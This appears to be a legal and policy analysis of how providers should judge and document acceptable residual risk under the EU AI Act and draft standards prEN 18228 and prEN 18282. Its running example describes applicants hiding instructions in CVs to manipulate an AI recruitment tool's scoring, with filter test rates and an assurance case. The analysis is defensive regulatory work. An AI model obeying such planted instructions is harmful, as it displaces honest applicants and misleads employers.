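The European directives on medical devices required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The version of ISO 14971 then in use treated this as equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the Commission objected in 2010. The 2012 European edition therefore included an annex requiring manufacturers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

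Before 2010, manufacturers had commonly scored their risks and left the low ones alone. After the change, the industry group of the bodies that certify devices reported that it was unclear how far manufacturers had to reduce risk before they could sell a product. Where manufacturers followed the consultants' advice to keep cost analyses in a separate document, the strict rule removed the reasoning from the files that assessors read.

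EU legislators settled part of the dispute in the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which contains the definition based on the benefit–risk ratio. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. The manufacturer doesn't have to reduce the unit's power below the effective level, because that would make it safer but useless.

The definition does not mention cost. The ISO guidance allows manufacturers to consider it indirectly, where a safety measure would make a device so expensive that patients could not get it, but says they should not use this argument to justify "unnecessary risk". By the same reasoning, the provider of the ambulance tool could not refuse to build its own model merely because the extra €2 million would reduce its profit. It could refuse if the expense would make the tool too expensive for ambulance services, because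 patients would then face the 18 delays a year that the tool prevents.

### What "as far as technically feasible" leaves open

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission took the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law but left out that law's definition of it. The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final Article 9(5) keeps Parliament's wording on feasibility but omits "reasonably" and the reference to stakeholders.

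This history supports a strict reading, because the legislators had a reasonableness test available and left it out of the paragraph on acceptance. Ordinary usage also supports it, since a measure can be technically feasible even if it is ruinously expensive.

Other parts of the article support the opposite reading. Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and paragraph 4 calls for an appropriate balance in implementing the measures. The phrase on feasibility also applies only to design and development. Other safeguards are required "where appropriate", which leaves more room for judgement.

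Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who wrote while negotiations were under way, argue for reasonableness. They take four factors from the law of negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how far it reduces the usefulness of the activity. For example, limiting all traffic to five kilometres an hour would save lives but make driving much less useful. They suggest ALARP as a compromise because risk managers already understand it and it gives safety more weight than cost. In their view, providers should resolve doubts in favour of precaution. Under a reasonableness test, the residual risk of a product with small benefits may be unacceptable even if the provider has done everything feasible to reduce it.

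A later article, *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, connects the final Act's terms to precaution, proportionality and ALARP. It reads Article 9(5) as requiring providers to reduce risks until any further step would be grossly disproportionate. It also concludes that, because this requirement is linked to the state of the art, providers may accept less residual risk as defences improve.

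This reading would work well in practice, but the Act does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate". Its text also offers less support for weighing benefits against risks than medical device manufacturers have. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk–benefit analysis.

The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to choose between the two readings. Until one does, a provider that omits a feasible design measure because of its cost takes a legal risk. Its best defence is to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, with the figures recorded in the risk management file. A provider that omits a €40,000 check because its competitors also omit it will struggle to justify that decision under either reading.

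### Companies accept risks that others bear

A provider saves money on every measure it leaves out, while callers, applicants or patients bear the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in whatever way lowers their costs. As an example of commercial pressure, they cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. Google may have been too cautious before, but its reason for changing had nothing to do with the people who bear the risk.

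ALARP does not solve this problem, because somebody has to put a value on the harm. In the ambulance example, the second check is well worth its cost if preventing a dangerous delay is worth €200,000. If the provider sets the value at €2,000, the same check costs twenty times what it is worth, and the provider can leave it out as grossly disproportionate, based on a calculation that looks just as rigorous.

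The provider knows its system better than anyone else, someone has to decide before the first sale whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and no authority could make that decision for every high-risk system in Europe. These are good reasons to let the provider estimate the risk, but weaker reasons to let it decide how much risk to strangers is acceptable.

### Risks to fundamental rights

The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, for which it is even harder to set a limit. The draft standard prEN 18228 defines harm as injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. An interference is an "impairment of the protection provided" and need not cause any detriment. In the draft's example, looking at another person's private information without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if it has no further consequences. So if attackers copy a university's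 application files, the provider of the admissions software cannot call the leak harmless just because nobody has used the files.

Prinzie points out in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods are lacking for fundamental rights. Prinzie gives the example of an AI system that wrongly refuses someone a place on a course, which may infringe the right to education. The system's benefits typically cannot compensate for such an infringement. Prinzie posted the piece on StandICT.eu, an EU-funded forum for people who work on standards, and asked other users for suggestions. The only reply recommended combining legal, technical and ethical perspectives and involving those affected, but offered no method for setting a limit.

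Prinzie's objection is strong. Any caller might be among the 18 patients a year who no longer wait dangerously long for an ambulance, so everyone has some reason to accept the tool. But a student who loses a place because an attacker altered her file gains nothing when the software assesses twenty others more fairly. The problem is worse if such errors mostly affect one ethnic group.

But the objection cannot mean that the probability of an interference must be zero. Human admissions officers also reject people wrongly, and burglars could steal paper files. In the *Kalkar* case, the German Federal Constitutional Court accepted a residual risk even to life. A provider that accepts a small chance of an attack does not permit the attacker to violate anyone's rights.

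The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which may be limited under certain legal conditions. This distinction is of limited use for security, because an attacker who alters a student's file will not meet those conditions. It does help to rank harms by severity. If an attacker manipulates an asylum tool and the authorities then return someone to a country that tortures them, the provider cannot weigh that harm against the benefit of faster processing.

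The draft's non-binding Annex C has headings on who must respect a right, on the right's scope, strength and character, and on assessing the extent of an interference. The definitions also distinguish rights that private companies have a legal responsibility to protect from rights that bind only states. A provider would be wrong to leave the second group out of its analysis, because Article 9 makes no such distinction and police forces and immigration offices also buy high-risk systems.

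A draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), is more specific about severity. It lists the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people at risk, whether the harm can be undone, and whether it affects children or others who are disproportionately at risk. Providers can influence whether a harm can be undone. For example, if the university reviews any rejection on request and keeps some places open for a month, a student whose file was altered may face a few weeks of worry instead of missing out on a degree.

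Fixed limits are therefore a better starting point for rights than a price. The provider of the admissions software could set the following criteria.

- No outsider can change an application through any known method without leaving a trace.
- Every rejected applicant can have a person review the decision while places are still available.
- Wrongful rejections after an attack do not fall mainly on one group.
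- Within these limits, attacks cause no more than one wrongful rejection per 10,000 applications.

An assessor can check the first three criteria without weighing benefits. The figure in the fourth is still a choice, which the provider would have to explain.

### Letting others have a say

The European Commission wrote in 2000 that judging what level of risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility". Under the AI Act, that responsibility has moved away from politicians. The legislators left "acceptable" undefined, the Commission requested standards, and the committee drafted a standard that lets the provider decide what level is acceptable.

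Several organisations have criticised this kind of delegation. The European Ombudsman, looking into a complaint from the civil society organisation Corporate Europe Observatory, notes that CEN and CENELEC have to make broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones. Corporate Europe Observatory had objected, among other things, that the Commission did not require the two bodies to publish who sits on the AI committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to resolve the difficult legal and political questions that the requirements raise. The European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC complain in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the line between what belongs in legislation and what standards bodies may decide is blurred. The committee was probably right not to fix an acceptable number of rights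 violations, but a software company has even less authority than a standards committee to speak for society.

As a modest remedy, providers could publish their criteria so that callers, journalists and competitors could compare them. Publishing a limit such as "at most one dangerous delay a year from manipulation" would not help an attacker. The Commission's 2021 proposal would at least have required providers to communicate the residual risks to users. The final Article 9(5) omits that sentence and refers instead to the information that deployers receive under Article 13.

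The draft standard, prEN 18228, is not easy for outsiders to access. In Finland, people could read and comment on it between 10 May and 9 July after registering with the national standards body, SFS (2026). In Germany, DIN sells it from €173.40.

Consultation would give the people at risk a more direct say. prEN 18228 defines it as seeking views before making a decision, and says it is useful when a provider defines its criteria. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft lists risk acceptability criteria among the subjects for consultation. One example calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about a system for recruiting or managing workers. But the corresponding clause says only that the provider "should consider" consultation, and the annex on how to do it is not binding. ETUC reported that this draft failed its enquiry vote and drew 1,288 comments, so the final standard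 may differ.

Providers should consult job applicants about the severity of harms and leave the probabilities to security testers. Applicants can explain whether they would rather lose an interview or have their current employer find out that they applied, but they can't estimate how often a planted instruction will get past a filter. Providers also need to consult more than their customers, because an employer that buys the tool gets its benefits but bears few of its risks.

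The cost of consultation is an obstacle. Most of the experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study saw prohibitive barriers to civil society's participation in writing standards. A charity that cannot afford to sit on one committee is unlikely to be able to advise hundreds of providers. Small providers could share a consultation, for example through a trade association that asks applicants once about a class of recruitment tools.

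Regulators could do the most to reduce providers' freedom to choose convenient values. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want a public body with political legitimacy to guide these judgements, and Article 96 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems. The guidelines could set a minimum value for preventing a serious injury, so that no provider could use €2,000 where others use €200,000. They could also set default criteria for common uses such as recruitment and admissions, and allow a provider to depart from them if it gave its reasons.

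Any such figures would be controversial, and the Commission may prefer to publish examples without numbers. But even a rough default figure would help, because an outside assessor could then object to the limit a provider had set, as well as check whether the provider had kept to it.

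## Justifying a remaining risk and reopening the judgement

Once a provider accepts a risk, it has to write down why. Someone may read that record years later, after a successful attack, to find out whether the provider judged badly or the facts changed afterwards.

### What belongs in the file

Clause 12 of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, covers documentation in about two pages. Its headings follow the order of the analysis and end with the instructions for use, but none mentions the remaining risk or the reason for accepting it. Clause 12.5, on cybersecurity risks, is the most likely place for both. The risk management draft, prEN 18228, provides for a separate risk management file (4.6), so a provider could easily end up with its test results in one file and the decision they support in another. The provider should at least link the two.

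Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the first sale and keep it up to date, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep it available for ten years. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices, the trade-offs the provider made, the cybersecurity measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The dates let an assessor check whether the provider set its limit before or after it knew the results.

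For the recruitment tool, the entry on hidden instructions might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Strangers upload CVs, and employers interview the ten highest-ranked applicants |
| Threat | An applicant hides instructions in a CV to raise their own score |
| Measures chosen | A filter, separate scoring of each CV, and no permission to do anything except write a score |
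| Measure rejected | A tick-box form instead of CVs, because applicants with unusual careers could not describe them |
| Test result | Five successes in 100 attacks by outside testers who knew how the filter works |
| Remaining risk | Up to 23 manipulated rankings a year |
| Reason for accepting it | The figure is below the limit of 25 that the provider set before the test |

Providers are most likely to leave out the measures they rejected, but an assessor needs to know which designs a provider considered to check whether it did everything technically feasible. Any technique the provider replaced under Principle 3 belongs in the same row. The reason for rejecting the form is good because it concerns harm to other applicants rather than the provider's costs.

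A provider may be unable to get some of the evidence. Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions for a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The system's provider is responsible for compliance but may struggle to get the necessary technical information from the model's developer. Developers of closed models keep much of this information secret, and even open models are hard to inspect. A provider in this position should record what it asked for, what it didn't get and what it tested itself instead, so that an assessor can judge how much the missing information matters.

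The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for a new class of "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Shorter forms make sense for a firm of eight people, but a company with 700 employees can rank millions of applicants, and the harm from a bad judgement depends on the number of applicants, not the size of the company.

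### Sound and weak reasons

Suppose the provider had written instead: "Our filter follows industry practice, comparable products carry the same risk, and no customer has reported a problem." Even if all of this is true, it doesn't justify the remaining risk. The provider doesn't identify the practice or show that it works, and its competitors may be making the same mistake. The lack of complaints isn't evidence that the filter works either, because employers and displaced applicants rarely find out about a manipulated ranking, so they would rarely complain even if the filter failed every time.

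A sound justification contains statements that could turn out to be false, such as "Outside testers who knew how the filter works succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts on the March version." An assessor could ask for the test report and find that the testers knew nothing about the filter. A quick way to check a justification is to replace the product's name with a competitor's. If the text still seems true, it contains nothing specific to the provider's product.

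Industry practice can still support a decision if the provider names the practice, cites someone who has tested it and explains why the test conditions resemble its own.

### An assurance case for the recruitment tool

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a record or a piece of code to support it. British regulators have long required such arguments, called safety cases, for nuclear plants and offshore platforms. No heading in prEN 18282 or prEN 18228 mentions assurance cases, but a provider can use one to organise the records it has to keep anyway.

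The main claim is that the remaining risk from instructions hidden in CVs is acceptable when employers use the tool to decide whom to interview.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions can change only the score of the CV that contains them | Program code, permission settings and failed attempts to trigger other actions | A new feature that lets the model send email |
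| At most 11.3% of attempts improve a ranking | Five successes in 100 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval that ends at 11.3% | A new trick, or a new model that falls for old ones |
| Applicants make at most 200 attempts a year | A scan of last year's 20,000 CVs that found 100 | A scan that finds more than 200 |
| No feasible design would reduce the risk without causing greater harm elsewhere | The record of rejected measures | A better design |
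| Up to 25 manipulated rankings a year are tolerable | The provider's reasons for the limit and a consultation with applicants | Signs that each one does more harm than the provider assumed |

Multiplying 200 attempts by 11.3% gives 22.6 manipulated rankings, just under the limit. If the testers had succeeded six times instead of five, the confidence interval would have ended at 12.6%, the result would have been 25.2, and the case would have failed. The provider's decision therefore depends on the outcome of a single test attack. A larger test would make the decision more reliable. With 50 successes in 1,000 attacks, the interval would end at about 6.5%, which gives 13 manipulated rankings.

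The last claim in the table is the weakest, because the limit is partly a value judgement and no test can confirm it. Stating this claim separately at least prevents the provider from hiding that judgement behind the test results.

The evidence also has to concern the same thing as the claim. Buscemi and colleagues sort checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The second claim in the table is about a finished product, so a model developer's published security results provide little evidence for it.

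People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because of its long record. A provider can reduce this bias by having someone outside the product team fill in the third column.

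### What deployers learn

Deployers get the instructions for use, but they don't normally see the assurance case or the rest of the technical documentation. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the required information includes the system's intended purpose, limitations, level of cybersecurity, potential risks and human oversight measures.

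The provider must state the level of cybersecurity that it has tested and that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. A phrase such as "protected by advanced security" is not enough. The recruitment tool's provider could write, if its tests show it, that invisible text in a CV may raise the CV's score, that this happened in 5 of 100 attacks by experts, and that the tool performs worse on scanned documents.

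An employer that knows this can have its recruiters compare each shortlisted CV with the text the tool extracted from it. If they find that an applicant cheated, they can return to the full list and invite the next applicant. For a vacancy with thousands of applicants, the employer can interview more people or do without the ranking. It can also send suspicious CVs to the provider, which might otherwise never learn that applicants are using a new trick.

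Some deployers have to plan for such cases. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems listed in Annex III. As Taylor Wessing explains, the assessment must include what the deployer will do if a risk materialises. Unlike a furniture company, a city council that recruits with the tool would have to decide beforehand how to correct a manipulated shortlist.

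### Do instructions shift the risk to the deployer?

A warning costs the provider almost nothing, and after an incident the provider can blame the recruiter who ignored it. Critics can fairly call this a transfer of responsibility. The risk itself stays with the honest applicant who misses the interview, rather than moving to the employer.

The law limits this transfer in two ways. Under Article 9(5), a warning can't replace a feasible design change. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In two notes in its risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC adds that this misuse can be unintentional and that it includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users. If a provider knows that busy recruiters skip a check, it has to assume they will skip it.

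A provider might try to avoid the problem by narrowing the intended purpose, for example by stating that the tool is unsuitable for CVs from unknown people. This should not work if the provider advertises the tool for public vacancies, because the Act's definition of intended purpose also covers promotional and sales materials.

Even so, the deployer largely controls some risks. Only the employer decides how many people to interview and how much time recruiters have. The provider should therefore give deployers instructions for managing these risks, but count them in its risk estimate only as far as it has evidence that deployers follow them. If the manual told recruiters to inspect all 20,000 CVs for hidden text, at two minutes each, they would need 667 hours. Few would do it, and a provider that assumed they did would underestimate the remaining risk. Checking ten shortlisted CVs per vacancy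 is realistic, and the tool can log how often recruiters open the originals.

### Warning customers without helping attackers

A precise warning also informs applicants who want to cheat. Instructions that go to hundreds of employers will not stay secret, so the provider should write them assuming that attackers will read them. Employers need to know that hidden text can work, how often it worked in tests and what to do about it. They don't need the wording of the five successful attacks. The provider can keep that in the technical documentation, which authorities may request and must treat as confidential.

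Anthropic handled two sets of findings in 2026 very differently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which put real systems at risk. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but advised everyone to move to newer standards.

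If details are withheld, an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell how urgent its own case is. After US agencies first mentioned the discoveries on 2 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

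Secrecy about hidden text in CVs is harder to defend. Applicants can already find free templates online, so a provider that left the trick out of its instructions would mainly keep employers ignorant of it.

### When to look at an accepted risk again

Both drafts provide for later review. Clause 11.2 of prEN 18282 covers "life cycle triggers" for testing, which suggests that certain events will require new tests. Clause 12 of prEN 18228 covers activities before and after a system goes on the market, with headings on collecting information, reviewing it and taking action. The draft defines "post-market" to cover everything from installation through maintenance and modifications to decommissioning, so the duty to monitor the risk continues after the sale.

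An assurance case makes these reviews easier because it shows which claim an event affects. The recruitment tool's provider could reopen its decision in these cases.

- The model changes. The provider repeats the attacks, adds new ones and recalculates the success rate. It does this for the monthly retraining too, even if it planned the retraining from the start and the Act therefore requires no new conformity assessment.
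- The use changes. If a large employer joins and the number of applications doubles, the number of attempts will probably rise as well.
- Someone publishes a new attack. More applicants may try it, and more of them may succeed.
- An incident occurs. One employer finds that half of a shortlist contains the same hidden sentence, which suggests that the filter misses it every time.
- Monitoring shows a trend. At a success rate of 11.3%, the provider reaches its limit of 25 manipulated rankings after about 221 attempts a year.
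- A better defence becomes available. The risk is the same as before, but the claim that no feasible design would reduce it may no longer hold.

Some changes go unnoticed. For example, a supplier may update a hosted language model without telling the companies that build on it. Acceptance of a remaining risk should therefore have an expiry date, after which the provider tests again even if nothing seems to have changed.

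The heading of clause 4.4.2 in prEN 18228 covers both establishing and updating the acceptability criteria for residual risk. An update can be legitimate, for instance if losing an interview harms applicants more than the provider thought. But if a provider finds 30 manipulated rankings and raises its limit from 25 to 35 in the same week, the change only conceals that it exceeded the original limit. The final standard should require a provider that changes a limit to record the old limit, the new one and a reason unrelated to the latest result.

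### Reporting duties

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert records that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, even though the security requirements for those products don't start until August 2028.

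It is less clear whether the monitoring and reporting rules already apply to recruitment tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. The monitoring and reporting rules are in Chapter IX, so on this reading they already apply. But the provision that makes a system high-risk is in Chapter III, Section 1, so a provider could argue that its tool will not be high-risk until 2 December 2027. A cautious provider will start monitoring now, since it needs the data for its risk estimate anyway.

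Providers normally report to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. According to Orrick, the Commission's AI Office receives the reports for systems under its own supervision. These include systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and infringements of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an attacker extracts applicants' files, the provider will probably have to report it. A single manipulated ranking may not qualify, and an attack that the filter stops does not. Authorities will therefore learn about some of the worst outcomes from these reports, but very little about how often people attack. The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to report a vulnerability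 that attackers are exploiting, even if no one has yet established serious harm.

### More attempts: the UK warning of November 2026

Accepting a remaining risk can stop being justified even if the provider changes nothing. On 24 November the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are using software that experts originally wrote for security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, but the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run.

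The NCSC's finding changes the number of attempts in a risk estimate. Suppose a provider accepted a weakness because it expected ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year was then 1%. With 1,000 attempts a year it is 63%, although the weakness is the same. If the agents learn from each attempt, the chance per attempt also rises.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had described this kind of failure three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he attributed the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find on a much larger scale. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can now find in minutes. A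 provider that accepted a risk because nobody was likely to look there can no longer justify it on that basis.

The warning concerns attacks on organisations' computer systems, so the recruitment provider should first review the risk that someone steals its files or replaces its model. It is only weak evidence that more applicants will hide instructions in CVs, and "marked rise" is too vague to use in a calculation. More reassuringly, the NCSC says that established security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current tools are noisy enough to detect easily, though later ones may not be.

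### Weaker protection: the cryptography statement of December 2026

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI affects a different input, the chance that an attack on encrypted data succeeds. The weaknesses the companies found are in the underlying mathematics, so they "have always existed". Even a careful estimate by a provider that relied on the affected algorithms was therefore too low from the start. In the NCSC's case, by contrast, a provider's estimate from early 2026 may have been correct at the time.

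Only a small group of people can calculate the new probability, because the companies have not published their methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a similar assessment by US agencies, which found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. These statements support a planned migration more than an emergency shutdown.

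They are less reassuring for data that stay sensitive for years. An attacker can copy encrypted applications today, including details of illnesses or disabilities, and keep them until decryption becomes practical. Moving to new algorithms later would not protect those copies. The same algorithm may also protect logins, stored files and backups, so a provider that counted these as separate layers of defence could lose them all at once.

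Even without knowing the details, the recruitment provider can list where its product uses cryptography, ask its suppliers when they will switch to the post-quantum standards, and delete old applications it no longer needs. The statement confirms that the discovered weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, so a safer alternative exists and keeping the old algorithms will become harder to justify.

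The justification should also consider how quickly a provider can replace its encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms, more than confidence in any one of them, as the real measure of readiness. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several years and now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027. A provider that can replace its encryption within weeks can reasonably accept more uncertainty about it than one whose supplier can't say when a replacement will be available.

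## What conformity with a standard proves

A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard does not have to prove from scratch that its system meets the law. Instead, an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not comply. This applies only to the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and it does not determine whether the victim of an attack gets compensation.

### From a vote to legal effect

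If national standards bodies approve prEN 18282 at the enquiry stage, the committee can publish it directly as a European standard. Following the published standard does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

The European Commission then assesses the published text. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it checks whether a standard guarantees the level of protection the law requires and complies with the standardisation request. It can hire outside consultants for such reviews, but for AI it relies on its own AI Office and Joint Research Centre. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a trial run. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together.

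If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A provider that applies prEN 18282 after publication but before citation may build a more secure product, but gains no legal advantage.

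### What Annex ZA has to settle

Annex ZA links the clauses of a standard to the legal requirements they cover. It is about three pages long in CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft and one page long in the risk management draft. The committee labels both annexes "informative", meaning they contain no requirements of their own, but a provider's legal position still depends on them.

The European Commission's standardisation request requires each standard to list in this annex the relevant requirements it covers only partly or not at all. The annex may not list a requirement as covered if another standard addresses it. Article 15(5) of the AI Act makes no exception for attackers who use a stolen password, but prEN 18282 leaves conventional security to other standards. The annex to prEN 18282 should therefore list Article 15(5) as only partly covered.

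The request also requires Annex ZA to state that the Act's definition prevails where a standard defines a term differently. A provider that counted only companies' losses could therefore not defend itself by citing the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk. The Act does not define "circumstances", but the request forbids definitions that contradict the aims of the legislation. The draft restricts the word to short-term conditions, which may give the Commission a reason to ask for a change.

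For the recruitment tool, conformity with prEN 18282 would help in some disputes and not in others.

| What happened | What conformity with the cited standard would prove |
|---|---|
| A customer's employee uploaded falsified hiring records | The tool presumably meets Article 15(5) as regards data poisoning |
| A thief used an administrator's stolen password | Nothing, because conventional security is outside the standard |
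| The provider accepted too many manipulated rankings | Nothing by itself, because Article 9 governs the remaining risk |
| The tool ranked women lower without any attack | Nothing, because the standard does not cover discrimination |

### How an authority can rebut the presumption

An authority that doubts the recruitment tool would first check whether the provider followed the standard. If the provider skipped a compulsory test, or tested the March version and sold the June version, it cannot rely on the presumption.

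If the provider did follow the standard, the authority has to show that the tool still falls short of Article 15(5). One successful attack is not enough, because the Act requires appropriate security, not complete security. The authority would have a stronger case if it showed that anyone with a free template from the internet can reach the top of the ranking, and that a simple change to the document reader would have stopped them.

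Sometimes a provider meets every requirement of a standard that is too weak. When an authority reports a non-compliant system to the Commission and other member states under Article 79, it must indicate whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard caused the non-compliance. A formal objection to the standard may follow, and if the Commission withdraws the standard's citation, every provider that relied on it loses the presumption of conformity.

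### Who does the checking

The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own system. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. An employer that sees the marking can conclude that the provider takes legal responsibility for the tool, but not that an outsider has examined it.

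Independent organisations known as notified bodies assess products such as lifts and many medical devices, including the AI in them. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist, it needs a notified body, which can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing.

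Citing prEN 18282 and its companion standards could therefore remove outside assessment for some of the most sensitive systems. Vague wording is especially harmful here, because a provider can interpret it generously without facing an assessor who might disagree.

Market surveillance authorities check systems after sale. They can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing, and can see the source code if other checks are not enough. Anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the Act can complain to them. But the applicant who dropped from tenth place to eleventh is unlikely to have such grounds, because they won't learn from the employer's rejection letter that someone else's CV contained hidden text.

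### A procedure or a level of security

The standardisation request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that, for AI, this means standards should define clearly and explicitly what providers must do and how assessors can verify it. A document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, and a long list of abstract requirements would be counterproductive.

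The European Commission's review checklist is even stricter. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible.

The risk management draft is hard to reconcile with these demands because it lets providers set their own limits for acceptable risk. Suppose two companies sell the same recruitment tool. One tolerates five manipulated rankings a year and the other 500. If both follow the prescribed process and stay within their limits, both conform, and their customers see the same CE marking. Conformity therefore shows that each company followed the process, but provides little evidence of how well the tool resists attack.

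prEN 18282 does not clearly fill this gap. Its scope clause promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal", but someone still has to set the goal. Subclause 5.3 has the promising title "Required outcomes". It starts on the same page as the next subclause and the beginning of Clause 6, so it is unlikely to contain detailed outcomes for each type of attack.

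The JRC's position is more moderate than the checklist's. The JRC accepts that a risk management standard need not prescribe specific measures for every AI system, but it wants clear requirements for processes and outcomes. It also wants providers to show that their measures work by testing them with suitable metrics and thresholds. A provider could choose its own threshold and still meet these demands if the standard specified how to choose and justify it.

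The Commission's checklist also favours requirements on the product over those on a company's competence or resources. prEN 18228 has subclauses on management responsibilities and staff competence. These should not disqualify it, because Article 9 requires a risk management system, and the Commission has also cited EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work.

### What an assessor can still reject

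Defenders of provider-set criteria can reply that an assessor has plenty to check even without a universal pass mark. In the recruitment example, the provider estimated 22.6 manipulated rankings a year from 200 attempts, just under its limit of 25.

Suppose the assessor finds that applications have since doubled and the share with hidden instructions hasn't changed. The provider should now assume 400 attempts and about 45 manipulated rankings. That exceeds the provider's own limit, so the tool fails, and the assessor doesn't need to judge how many manipulated rankings society should tolerate.

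This is a good reply to the claim that provider-set criteria make assessment meaningless. Many bad files contain errors of this kind, and a provider that must write down its assumptions will find some of them itself. But a provider with a limit of 500 and an accurate calculation would pass the same checks.

If Annex ZA lists prEN 18228 as covering Article 9(5) in full, a provider that follows the standard can argue that the law presumes its remaining risk to be acceptable, even though only the provider has judged that risk. The committee could prevent this, the worst consequence, by stating in the annex that the standard covers the process for judging the risk but not the judgement itself. An authority could then challenge a limit of 500 directly under the Act. Providers would lose some legal certainty, but only about whether their remaining risk is acceptable, which the standard does not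 determine.

It is not clear whether anyone raised this during the enquiry. No substantive comments on the cybersecurity draft appear to be public, and the Lithuanian standards body's portal shows none in its entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft. National bodies may well have sent criticism to the committee without publishing it.

### After a successful attack

A successful attack does not in itself prove that the provider broke the law. If the provider followed the cited standard and has documentation that supports its decisions, an authority will find it hard to justify a fine. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

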